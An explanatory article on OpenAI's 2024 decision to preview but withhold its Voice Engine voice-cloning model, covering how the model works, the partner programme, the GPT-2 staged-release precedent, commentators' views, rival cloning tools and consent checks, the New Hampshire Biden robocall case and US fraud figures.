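# OpenAI's Voice Engine and the 2024 dispute over withholding voice cloning

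## What Voice Engine does and what OpenAI withheld

On 29 March 2024 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, publicly previewed Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's voice from 15 seconds of recorded speech, but said it would not release the model widely for now. The company wrote in the announcement, *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), that imitating people's voices carries "serious risks, which are especially top of mind in an election year".

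New Hampshire authorities were then investigating robocalls that had reached thousands of voters with an artificial version of President Joe Biden's voice, and several startups already sold similar voice-cloning technology, according to Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024).

Text-to-speech software turns written text into spoken audio. *Voice Cloning*, a research survey by Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), divides such a system into three parts. A text-analysis module works out how to pronounce the words. An acoustic model then predicts the rhythm, intonation, stress and timbre of the speech (timbre is the quality that makes one person's voice different from another's). Finally, a vocoder turns those predictions into an audio waveform. Some newer systems merge these parts, but the division is a useful guide to the steps involved.

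Voice cloning is text-to-speech that imitates a particular person's voice from a recording. Most of the work in cloning goes into the acoustic model, because listeners recognise a person by rhythm and timbre. A clone can speak any sentence, including ones the person never said, which makes it both useful and dangerous.

### How the model works

OpenAI explained how the model works ten weeks after the preview, in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). OpenAI trained the model on recordings of speech paired with their transcripts, and the model learned to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make for a given text. The recordings covered different voices, accents and speaking styles, so the model can produce the same sentence as many different kinds of speaker would say it.

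To make Voice Engine speak as a particular person, a user supplies text and a 15-second sample of that person's speech. The model then generates audio by diffusion, starting with random noise and removing it in stages, each of which brings the audio closer to how that person would say the text.

Voice Engine takes the voice sample as an input alongside the text. OpenAI does not fine-tune the model for each speaker, which would mean training the finished model further on recordings of that person, changing its internal numbers to suit the voice.

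An older experiment gives a sense of how much work this saves. Arık, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples*, compared cloning with and without fine-tuning at the Chinese company Baidu. Their system can be written as

audio = f(text; W, e)

where W stands for the model's weights, which all speakers share, and e for an "embedding", a short list of numbers that describes one speaker. To clone a new voice by fine-tuning, the researchers searched for the values of e, or of W and e together, that made the generated audio differ least from real recordings of that person. This search is a small training run, and every new speaker needs one. The alternative was a second network, g, which calculates the embedding directly from a sample: e = g(sample). Once trained, g works for any speaker without further adjustment.

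Adjusting the embedding alone took about eight hours per voice. Adjusting the whole model took between half a minute and five minutes but required storing about 25 million numbers for each speaker. The second network cloned a voice in 1.5 to 3.5 seconds and required storing 512 numbers. In 2018, fine-tuning produced slightly more natural and more faithful speech than the second network did.

These timings come from a much older and simpler system, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether Voice Engine contains anything like the network g. But the reason for the saving still applies. Without a training run for each voice, adding a voice requires little more than the clip, and one copy of the model can serve every speaker. Azzuni and El Saddik call this approach "zero-shot" cloning.

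The software developer Simon Willison found this surprising. In *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, a blog note on OpenAI's explanation, Willison (2024) wrote that he had assumed OpenAI trained its flagship voices on much larger samples. He compared the 15-second clip to a prompt, the text a user types to steer a chatbot. He also pointed out that OpenAI's explanation omitted the large quantity of general speech the model must have learned from. OpenAI gave no figure for that quantity or for the size of the model, which it had described in March only as "small".

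### Who had access, and to what

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and first tested it internally on a mix of public and private voice samples. From the summer of 2023, it showed the technology to policymakers and discussed the risks with them. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, was given an early demonstration. In *OpenAI is risk-testing Voice Engine, but the risks are clear*, she recalled a small meeting about a year before the preview where she had to read out a paragraph of seemingly random text. Soon the conference room's loudspeakers were playing her own voice, saying words she "had never said and would never say".

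The first product followed on 25 September 2023, when OpenAI launched Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud. Users could choose among five preset voices. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), a casting call in May 2023 drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. The casting team cut these to 14, OpenAI chose five, and the actors flew to San Francisco in June and July to record.

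OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), that the technology could help malicious actors impersonate public figures or commit fraud, and gave this as its reason for limiting the technology to voice chat. Its caution in March 2024 was therefore at least six months old, so the election year can't have been the whole reason for it.

OpenAI made an exception from the start. On the day Voice Mode launched, it disclosed that the streaming company Spotify was using the same technology to translate podcasts in the podcasters' own voices. Spotify named Lex Fridman, Dax Shepard and Steven Bartlett among the hosts taking part, and planned versions in Spanish, French and German. These custom voices were made for one customer from recordings of particular people, and the public could listen to the results.

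On 6 November 2023 OpenAI opened a text-to-speech service that other companies could build into their own software, with prices starting at $0.015 per 1,000 characters of text (OpenAI, *New models and developer products announced at DevDay*, 2023). Voice Engine powered the service's six preset voices, which Speech Technology's *OpenAI Launches TTS Models and APIs* lists as Alloy, Echo, Fable, Onyx, Nova and Shimmer. For each voice, a professional actor had recorded a 15-second sample. Developers could not create voices from their own samples. OpenAI told them in its developer guide, *Text to speech*, that a custom copy of one's own voice was "not something we support".

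Late in 2023 OpenAI began privately testing custom voices with a small group of partners, and it made these tests public in March 2024. About ten developers had access, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. OpenAI had told reporters earlier that month that it would admit as many as 100 through an application process, but it dropped that plan after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers.

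OpenAI withheld the public's ability to use its own voice samples with Voice Engine. The model was already producing the voices that spoke to ChatGPT's users and read text aloud for them, and it supplied voices to paying developers. The technical gap between these uses and public cloning is very small. A preset voice and a clone of a stranger come from the same model by the same steps, and differ only in whose 15-second sample is used and who chose it. To offer cloning to everyone, OpenAI did not have to finish or improve the model, but it did have to decide whom to trust with the choice of sample.

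### The partners and their rules

OpenAI named five of the organisations testing custom voices. One was Age of Learning, an education company that used Voice Engine for scripted voice-overs and, together with the language model GPT-4, for spoken replies to pupils. HeyGen, which makes video avatars for businesses, used it to translate people's speech into other languages in their own voices. Voice Engine kept the speaker's native accent, so a French speaker's English still sounded French. Dimagi, which builds tools for community health workers, used it to give the workers spoken feedback in languages such as Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Livox offered people who cannot speak a choice of less robotic voices for their communication devices.

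The fifth partner was Lifespan, a hospital group in Rhode Island, and its first patient, Alexis "Lexi" Bogan, became the best-known case for the technology. O'Brien (2024) profiled her in *Meet the 21-year-old woman who lost her voice to disease*. In August 2023 surgeons spent ten hours removing a tumour that was pressing on her brain stem. The operation damaged her tongue muscles and vocal cords, and afterwards even her family struggled to understand her.

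Bogan's doctors took a 15-second clip from a video she had recorded for a high school project, in which she explained how to make a pasta salad. Kitchen noise spoiled other parts of the recording, but they also kept the clip short on purpose because future patients might have only a brief voicemail. In April 2024 they gave her a phone app that only she can use. She types, and the app speaks in her teenage voice. It occasionally made mistakes, such as mispronouncing a word, but when she typed "ha ha ha ha" it sounded like her old laugh. By May she was using the app about 40 times a day.

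This is a press report about one patient, not a clinical trial. Still, the case shows why the short sample matters, because a system that needed an hour of clean speech would have been useless to her. But a brief voicemail is also about as much audio as a fraudster might get.

OpenAI's contracts prohibited its partners from impersonating anyone without consent or a legal right to do so. Partners had to get the original speaker's explicit and informed consent and tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated. They also could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices.

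OpenAI backed the contract with two technical measures. It watermarked the audio with a hidden signal that lets the company trace a clip back to Voice Engine, and it monitored how partners used the model. Neither measure stops anybody from making a clone. The watermark helps only after a suspicious clip has turned up, and only if the clip came from OpenAI's model. Otherwise OpenAI relied on knowing its partners, which is feasible with ten but much less so with the general public. O'Brien quotes Jeff Harris, who led the product at OpenAI, as saying that the company had been "very limited in who we're giving the technology to" in order to ensure consent and keep the voices out of politics.

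### Two conditions and four requests

OpenAI believed that any broad deployment of voice-cloning technology, by itself or by others, should include two safeguards. One was a speaker consent check, a technical test that the person whose voice is being cloned knows of it and agrees. The other was a no-go voice list, which would detect and block voices too similar to those of prominent people, such as politicians and celebrities. Everyone else would have to depend on the consent check.

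OpenAI did not explain in March how either safeguard would work, how often it might fail or who would decide which people count as prominent. The consent check had not yet been built. In May, Harris said the company's next step was a secure tool of this kind, which would let users replicate only their own voice. (OpenAI now offers custom voices made from recordings to eligible customers, who must supply a recording of the speaker's consent.) Harris also said that a check requiring people to prove their identity by speaking would be "limiting for a patient like Lexi", who had lost her speech suddenly. For such patients he wanted somewhat freer access and "high-trust relationships", especially with medical providers, which would in effect replace the technical test with a doctor's word in the cases that best support the technology.

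OpenAI also urged four steps on the rest of society:

- phasing out voice login, the use of a customer's voice as proof of identity, for bank accounts and other sensitive information;
- exploring policies to protect the use of people's voices in AI;
- educating the public about what AI can do, including the possibility of deceptive content;
- speeding up the development and adoption of ways to track where audio and video come from.

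Voice login was the most concrete of these. The New York Times reported in *OpenAI Unveils A.I. Technology That Recreates Human Voices* that the company was particularly worried about criminals using cloned voices to get past the voice checks on online bank accounts. Awkwardly, OpenAI called its own proposed consent check "voice authentication" in the same post. If that check worked by comparing voices, a good enough clone from another company's tool might defeat it as it would defeat a bank's.

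In June OpenAI listed the same four steps, this time as goals that the preview was supporting. It set no date for them or for a release, and did not promise to release Voice Engine. The company wrote in both posts that people needed to understand where the technology was heading, "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not".

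## Precaution, publicity or a matter for regulators: the main views

OpenAI declined to promise a release, so commentators argued about what the preview was for. Some saw a sensible precaution, some saw publicity, and others thought a company should not be deciding whether to release the model at all. These camps overlap. The two writers who came closest to calling the preview a publicity exercise also thought that OpenAI should never have built the model.

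### The argument for a limited preview

The case for OpenAI's approach is that a limited preview let the company warn people about voice cloning and decide later whether to release it widely. If OpenAI had said nothing, banks would have had less reason to drop voice login and lawmakers less reason to act. If it had opened cloning to everyone, it could have closed the service later, but it could not have undone any fraud in the meantime. OpenAI wrote that it hoped to "start a dialogue on the responsible deployment of synthetic voices", and that these conversations and its small tests would inform a decision about "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale".

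Andrew Grotto, a security fellow at Stanford University who had worked on cybersecurity policy for the Obama and Trump administrations, agreed that OpenAI was "doing the right thing" by holding the model back until "more guardrails against abuse are in place" (Wright, 2024, *AI experts weigh the opportunities & risks of OpenAI’s Voice Engine*).

Cloned voices also give more reason for caution than AI text or pictures, because they are harder to detect. In *That robot sounds just like you*, Nover pointed out that in early 2024 AI text was often clumsy, AI images gave people extra fingers and AI video was full of glitches, but a cloned voice gave listeners no such clues. He thought the announcement felt "less like a product launch and more like a warning shot".

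Schaake, who had heard the prototype speak in her own voice, did not think OpenAI needed a trial to find out what could go wrong. The fake Biden calls had already shown that, as had criminals who phoned parents in what sounded like their children's voices. OpenAI could reply that it was testing safeguards as well as risks, but a company can't learn much about how fraudsters behave from about ten chosen partners, all under contract. The preview could show whether cloning was useful to a hospital or a translation business, but it could not test the speaker consent check, the safeguard on which a public release would mostly depend, because that check did not exist yet.

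The record of one partner, HeyGen, gave a reason to worry about that safeguard. HeyGen's website said it required a person's consent before using their voice, but Parmy Olson reported in Bloomberg Opinion's *OpenAI Can Clone Voices. That Doesn’t Mean It Should* that somebody had used HeyGen to clone Olga Loiek, a Ukrainian YouTuber, without her knowledge. Hundreds of videos on a Chinese social media app used Loiek's body and voice, and she found HeyGen's mark on one of them. Nothing in Olson's account connects Voice Engine itself to the videos, but it shows that a consent rule can fail at a company OpenAI had chosen to trust.

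### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI had withheld a model before. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that writes text by predicting the next word, but released only a much smaller version. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, online impersonation and the mass production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would at first limit how many did so and give the field time to discuss what to do.

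OpenAI then published GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, a process it called staged release. It released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. The larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, which also made them more useful to spammers. Between releases, researchers could study the versions already out, and their findings could inform the decision on the next one. OpenAI also worked with four research institutions to study misuse, bias, the detection of generated text and readers' responses to it.

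Cornell University, one of these partners, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model, since it would add little to what the public already had. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another partner, showed that GPT-2 could be misused by fine-tuning it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on alone. But the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

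That outcome is hard to interpret, because the caution may have worked or malicious users may have had little use for GPT-2. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in OpenAI's main report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, that their monitoring of public forums could miss the most capable groups, such as those working for governments.

By November the delay also did little to keep the technology from anyone, and served more to set a precedent. Students at Brown University had already published a similar model, partly to show that they could. (Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his own copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers.) Other groups had released larger language models since August. OpenAI kept to its original plan anyway, to provide "a test case of a full staged release process".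 Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and would have to create them if none existed.

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of the GPT-2 report, later moved to the AI company Hugging Face and placed staged release within a wider scheme. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access:

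- fully closed;
- gradual or staged;
- hosted, where people use the model on the developer's own servers;
- through an interface that other companies can build into their software;
- downloadable;
- fully open, with all components public.

Voice Engine was at several of these levels at once, because developers could already pay to use its preset voices while only a few partners could clone voices. OpenAI had staged GPT-2's release by model size, but it staged Voice Engine's by user and use.

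The comparison with GPT-2 is weaker than it looks for two further reasons. First, OpenAI let people download GPT-2, and a company cannot recall files once others have copied them. Voice Engine ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could watch accounts and shut them down, which Solaiman counts as an advantage of hosted access. A mistaken release would therefore have been easier to correct. Second, in 2019 OpenAI was waiting to see whether anyone would misuse text generators at all, but by March 2024 people were already misusing voice cloning. OpenAI also set no timetable for its next step with Voice Engine, although Solaiman describes staged release as taking place over a predetermined time.

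### Reach and marginal risk

If similar tools were already on sale, the harm that matters to the decision is the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what those tools make possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new cloning service attracts 1,000 people who want to deceive others. If 900 of them would otherwise have used a rival's service, the release adds 100 deceivers, plus any extra damage the other 900 can do with a better tool.

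A similar dispute arose earlier over GPT-2, when sceptics pointed out that people had long been able to fake pictures with Photoshop. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. So the existence of an older tool does not settle whether to release a new one that is much easier to use or reaches many more people.

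The best argument that a release by OpenAI in particular would have added harm is that it would have reached more people. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between making a model available and making it practical to use. A simple interface opens a model to people without technical skills, some of whom have bad intentions. One of their examples is deepfake apps, which put a simple interface on an image generator. People have used these apps to make intimate images of others without consent, and both the users and the victims have included minors. Many of those users would presumably never have set up an image generator themselves.

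A huge number of people already used OpenAI's ChatGPT. Adding cloning to it would have exposed the feature to people who had never looked for a specialist service, and some of them might have tried it on a classmate or a former partner out of spite or boredom. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that easy-to-use interfaces can enable harm by otherwise unskilled people. They also thought that staged release mainly held back people of low and middling skill and did less to stop well-funded groups.

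But cloning a voice already took little money or skill. According to Nover, the maker of the fake Biden robocall said it had cost only $150 and had used technology from the startup ElevenLabs. The reach argument therefore has to rest on how many people would come across the tool by chance, which nobody had measured for voices. *Beyond Release* compares language models, so its argument applies to voice cloning only by analogy.

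A release might even have reduced some risks, if it drew people away from services with weaker rules to one that watermarked its audio and monitored its users. In Axios' *OpenAI reveals artificial intelligence tool to re-create human voices*, Ina Fried expected similar tools with fewer safeguards to appear whatever OpenAI did. But fraudsters have no reason to choose a service that monitors them, so the people most likely to switch are honest customers, whose clones were not the problem.

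### The charge of publicity

Calling a product too dangerous to release also suggests that it is very good. OpenAI's March post did not compare Voice Engine with rival tools, but journalists did. Biometric Update ran the headline *OpenAI says its voice cloning tool is too effective for public release*. In *Even OpenAI says its new voice cloning tool has major potential for misuse*, Kerr told listeners of the American broadcaster NPR that cloning used to take eight hours of audio and that earlier scams had relied on "technology far more basic". However, Baidu's researchers had cloned voices from a few short samples in 2018. Wright wrote that platforms such as ElevenLabs could not recreate a real person's voice, although the Biden robocall had recreated one two months earlier.

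The public could judge Voice Engine only by samples OpenAI selected. Whatever the company intended, the preview made its model look more exceptional than it was.

Few critics said outright that the purpose was publicity. The clearest was Dave Karpf (2024), a scholar of political communication, who wrote that OpenAI wants to look like the company building the future and careful enough to get it right. In his view, it keeps announcing products "in order to dazzle journalists". He admired how skilfully OpenAI times its announcements but did not believe its story.

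Olson asked whether OpenAI was being cautious "or using caution as a form of PR". She pointed out that in the nine months OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model, it became a for-profit company and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, so its incentives had changed by the time it released the model. She expected the same pattern with Voice Engine and told readers not to be surprised if it came out later in 2024. The timing of GPT-2's release fits her suspicion, but it also fits OpenAI's account, since the company had described its staged approach by May 2019 and published the findings it said it relied on.

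Biometric Update remarked only that OpenAI "has rung this particular bell before", citing its video generator Sora as one example. Fortune also noted that OpenAI had announced Sora without releasing it widely, but drew no conclusion about the company's motive.

The accusation was more common in 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that most of the response from academics in the field was negative, and that many saw no reason to withhold the model except to attract media attention. EFF, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold it but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which had used a staged release for its own language model, Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded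 OpenAI's intent but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

OpenAI's own monitoring suggests that a public warning about a dangerous tool can also reach people who might want to misuse it. Solaiman and colleagues found people on public forums discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and attributed this to the media attention after the launch. The discussion had declined by mid-May, those involved seemed to understand little about the technology, and the researchers saw no resulting harm.

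The firmest evidence of commercial plans is OpenAI's application to register Voice Engine as a trademark, filed on 19 March 2024, ten days before the preview. USPTO.report, a trademark research site, lists the application as "intent to use", meaning that the applicant plans to use the name in business but has not yet done so. The application covered software for generating, recognising and translating speech, and for "building digital voice assistants". Fortune took this as a sign that OpenAI might compete with products such as Amazon's Alexa.

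Companies often file trademarks that never become products, as AI Business' *OpenAI Offers Clue to Voice Assistant Plans* noted. According to TrademarkDir's *VOICE ENGINE*, the trademark office issued a final refusal of OpenAI's application for "Voice Engine" on 31 May 2025, OpenAI did not respond, and the application lapsed that September.

The filing is weaker evidence of OpenAI's motive than it might seem. None of the many software items it lists deals specifically with imitating a particular person, and OpenAI was already selling preset voices from the same model, so its wish to make money from Voice Engine was already known. A company that hopes to sell a product also has commercial reasons to fear a scandal over it. The filing shows that OpenAI planned to do business under the name, but the company could have planned that and still been sincerely worried about cloning.

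### Whether the company should be the judge

Schaake objected that the public's safety should not depend on which company happens to be careful, though she did not accuse OpenAI of bad faith. If one firm holds back, she argued, another will "sooner or later" release the same technology. She wanted independent assessment of such tools and a "level playing field", with the same rules for companies that pace their releases and those that rush. The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, had declared AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, but this covered only one use of the technology.

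Her story also counts in OpenAI's favour because the demonstration made her take synthetic voices seriously, though it did not persuade her that OpenAI should manage the problem.

Solaiman's work gives her position some support from inside the industry. Solaiman wrote that a developer usually knows its own system best, but that judging the effects on society takes expertise from many disciplines, which one organisation rarely has. In 2023 there was no standards body to define a responsible release. The GPT-2 report had already described a related difficulty. The effect of one laboratory's decision often depends on what the others decide, and OpenAI could not find out how far most attempts to copy its model had got. A regulator could require companies to disclose such information, which a competitor has no power to do.

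But equal rules would not necessarily be neutral. Karpf suspected that OpenAI would welcome regulation that suited it and hindered less responsible competitors. A large company can more easily afford consent checks and a no-go voice list than a startup can, and the maker of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot enforce either on its users. Solaiman describes a tension between controlling risk and concentrating power in a few rich companies. These concerns are a reason to design the rules carefully, but they do not refute Schaake's main point, because without any rules the least careful seller sets the standard.

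Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected even to the limited preview. He told Kerr that scammers were already using cloned voices to phone parents and say that their child was hurt and needed money. Despite its restrictions, he said, OpenAI was still developing and deploying technology that leads to harm, adding, "you're doing it to profit."

Farid's charge is too simple as a description of the ten-partner test. The harms in the NPR report all came from other tools, and the test had given Lexi Bogan her voice back. The charge is stronger against the industry as a whole, because each company that improves voice cloning puts pressure on the others to keep up, even if no fraudster uses its product.

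Olson also doubted the medical benefits. She argued that people who cannot speak need a synthetic voice, but that it does not have to be a copy of anyone's. That is true of much of what the partner Livox offered, but not of Bogan, who wanted to sound like herself again. Olson's argument about victims was stronger. A no-go voice list protects prominent people, but she expected the harm to fall mostly on ordinary people, as deepfake pornography had fallen mostly on young women who were not famous. She also feared for actors' livelihoods, which a consent check would not protect if studios stopped hiring them.

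Karpf thought the responsible course was not to create such a product, with one exception: building a cloning model to find ways of breaking or tracing clones. OpenAI said its internal prototype had been essential to its safety research and had informed its safeguards, so the two are closer on this point than Karpf's tone suggests. They disagree about whether the company should then sell the model's capabilities.

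### What the disagreement turns on

If fraudsters could already make cheap and convincing voice clones, withholding Voice Engine protected few of their victims. It may have done more to prevent casual misuse by people who would try a feature inside ChatGPT but would not look for one elsewhere. A careless release would also matter more if rival services had strict checks.

A delay is also more valuable if somebody uses the time. The pauses in the GPT-2 release led to a detector, several outside studies and a template agreement for sharing models with researchers. The equivalent for Voice Engine would be a working consent check, a no-go voice list and banks abandoning voice login. OpenAI could build the first two itself, but it could only press banks to drop voice login.

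OpenAI's motive is harder to establish, since a sincere company and a cynical one could both have published the same preview. Motive doesn't affect whether withholding the tool reduced harm, because a fraudster without the tool is equally hampered whatever OpenAI's reasons were. It does matter where the public has to take OpenAI's word, for instance that it monitors its partners properly or that a safeguard works well enough to permit a wider release. An independent assessor of the kind Schaake wanted could check these claims directly.

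## Did withholding it keep voice cloning from anyone?

In March 2024 anyone who wanted to clone a voice could pay a startup a few dollars or download a free model, so OpenAI's decision to withhold Voice Engine didn't keep voice cloning from people who went looking for it. The decision may have kept it from people who would never have looked, but they don't appear in records of misuse.

### Tools on sale and free to download

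ElevenLabs, whose software was used for the fake Biden calls, sold the best-known service. Its cheapest plan with cloning cost $5 a month. Cloning a voice took about a minute of audio, which was more than Voice Engine's 15 seconds but less than many people have posted online. Users had to confirm that they had the right to the voice. In early 2024 ElevenLabs also began blocking clones of candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain, a no-go voice list of the kind OpenAI later proposed.

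Other sellers were no stricter. In June 2024 the investigative outlet Proof examined eight popular platforms and found that most made little or no attempt to confirm consent. Senator Maggie Hassan cited this finding in letters to ElevenLabs and a rival, Lovo. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published the letters that April.

Two larger companies, Microsoft and Meta, had also built voice cloning models and withheld them. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2023) describes Microsoft's VALL-E, which needed three seconds of a person's speech to clone their voice. It converts audio into a string of codes and predicts the next code much as a chatbot predicts the next word. *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas et al., 2023) presents Meta's model of the same name, which learned by filling in missing stretches of recordings with the help of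 a transcript. It could imitate a voice from two seconds of speech, and Meta said it did not release the model because of the risk of misuse.

But Meta and Microsoft both published their methods. In *F5-TTS* (2024), Chen, Niu and colleagues trained a model on the same gap-filling task as Meta's Voicebox and released its weights online. OpenAI published no comparable paper on Voice Engine, so it gave imitators less help than Meta or Microsoft had.

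People could also download a cloning model before the preview. *OpenVoice* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses one component to read the text aloud in a stock voice, with the accent, rhythm and emotion the user wants, and another to change the timbre to match a short clip of the target speaker. The startup MyShell had already run OpenVoice in its own service, where people used it tens of millions of times in 2023. So cloning had spread well beyond specialists, though the count doesn't show how many people used it or what they made.

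Open-weight models have improved since. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a family of models that clone a voice from three seconds of speech and cover ten languages. Alibaba released them under a licence that permits commercial use. Microsoft, which had not released VALL-E, released an open-weight speech model called VibeVoice in August 2025. It removed the code within weeks after finding that people were using it in unintended ways, but others had already copied the files.

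Fraudsters can also now answer a victim's questions live in a cloned voice, where they once had to play a prepared recording. Hassan's letters cite September 2025 research by the security firm NCC Group, which found that the tools for cloning a voice in real time were "accessible to those with even limited technical and financial means".

### How sellers checked for consent

A year after OpenAI called for speaker consent checks, the American non-profit Consumer Reports tested whether voice cloning companies had them. It published the results in March 2025 as *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Its technology policy director, Justin Brookman, described the method to a Senate subcommittee that May (Brookman, 2025, *Statement of Justin Brookman*). The researchers chose six free or cheap products with differing safeguards, then tried to clone a colleague's voice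 from audio anyone could find online.

They easily cloned voices with products from four of the six companies: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four only asked users to confirm, usually by ticking a box, that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required more. Four of the six companies, including Descript, required only a name, an email address or both to open an account, which would make a fraudster hard to trace.

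The stronger checks also had weaknesses, according to IT Brew (2025), though NBC Miami described Descript's as "somewhat effective". Consumer Reports picked the products partly for their differences, so four out of six is not an estimate for the whole industry. It also tested only whether a stranger could make a clone, not how often strangers do. Still, the result counts against OpenAI's hope that the preview would lead to consent checks on every widely available cloning service, since some of the best-known sellers had not adopted them a year later.

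Brookman listed remedies that closely resemble OpenAI's proposals, including consent checks, watermarks and blocking influential people's voices. He also suggested that companies consider supervising voice cloning, roughly as OpenAI was doing with its partners, instead of offering it as a do-it-yourself product. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged to Claburn that open-source software complicates the matter, but thought it was still worth pressing American companies to do better. That seems right, because a check on the easiest services stops people who would give up at the first obstacle, even if it doesn't stop someone prepared to install a model.

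Speechify came under scrutiny again in July 2026, when the Consumer Federation of America (2026), a consumer advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to investigate it. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared the case. According to the group's *Draft Complaint* (2026), Speechify advertised its cloning plan at $19 a month, and the plan worked from a clip of 5 to 60 seconds. By then Speechify also asked users to read a script aloud, but the group alleges that this step did not establish consent.

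The testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure who had not licensed his. They got Speechify's voices to read scripts modelled on known scams, including a boss asking for gift cards and a grandchild begging for bail money. They also cloned Joe Biden's voice from one of his speeches and had the clone repeat the New Hampshire robocall. If the tests are accurate, people could still make that recording with a mainstream product two and a half years after the original caused a national scandal.

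These remain allegations by an advocacy group. The tests show what Speechify made possible, but they don't show that a criminal used it. The group's announcement includes no reply from the company.

### The New Hampshire robocall

The original robocall is the best-documented case of cloning in an election. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), political consultant Steve Kramer wrote a script in which Biden told Democrats not to vote in the state's presidential primary. On the morning of 20 January 2024, he emailed it to an acquaintance, who made two audio versions with ElevenLabs and sent them back just over an hour later. The next evening, two days before the vote, a calling company placed 9,581 calls.

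The acquaintance was Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician. According to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*, he said the recordings took about 20 minutes to make and that he believed Biden's campaign had authorised the work. If he did believe that, he could have ticked a consent box in good faith. ElevenLabs closed his account afterwards.

Besides using a cloned voice, Kramer made the calls appear to come from the number of a former state party chair who was helping to run a campaign for Biden. He told investigators that people in New Hampshire were more likely to answer a local number. The FCC fined him $6 million for the false caller ID, not for the cloned voice.

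In a separate ruling on 8 February 2024, the agency had put AI voices under the existing restrictions on artificial and prerecorded voices, as the law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). Callers who meet those restrictions may still use AI voices in robocalls, although headlines said the ruling had made this illegal.

The penalties have had little effect on Kramer himself. A state jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025, though he had admitted creating the calls (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). In November a federal court ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters after he failed to appear, and he said he would pay neither that nor the fine (Insurance Journal, 2025). The judgment also bars him from similar robocalls, according to the League of Women Voters, which brought the suit.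 Lingo Telecom, one of the companies that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million (WBUR, 2024).

OpenAI's restraint made no difference to Kramer, because a rival's website did the job in minutes.

### Fakes in the 2024 elections

OpenAI had cited the election year as a special reason for caution, and other fake recordings did circulate. Brookman mentions one from August 2024 that sounded like Barack Obama regretting that Donald Trump's would-be assassin had missed. In an earlier one, from Slovakia, a leading candidate seemed to boast about rigging the 2023 election.

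In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections that the magazine Wired had collected. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate a candidate's words. For each of the deceptive cases, they estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

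By that reasoning, Kramer could have hired a Biden impressionist. This supports the view that one more cloning tool would have changed little in politics, where a campaign needs only one good recording and can pay for it. It is less relevant to frauds that need a different voice for each victim. The collection covers images and video as well as audio, and includes only cases that somebody noticed.

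### What the fraud figures count

The figures for fraud are much larger, but few of them are about cloned voices. Two American agencies collect most of the reports. The FTC counts imposter scams, in which a criminal pretends to be somebody else by any means, including text and email. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first counted complaints that mention AI in its report for 2025, which the trade publication PPC Land summarised.

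| Reported in the US for 2025 | Losses | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints to the FBI centre | $20.9 billion | Online crime of every kind |
| Imposter scams (FTC) | $3.5 billion | Any impersonation, with or without AI |
| FBI complaints mentioning AI | $893 million | Chatbots, fake video and other AI as well as voices |
| Investment fraud within that AI total | $632 million | Includes fake celebrity endorsements |
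| Distress scams (FBI) | More than $5 million | Calls from a supposed relative in an emergency |

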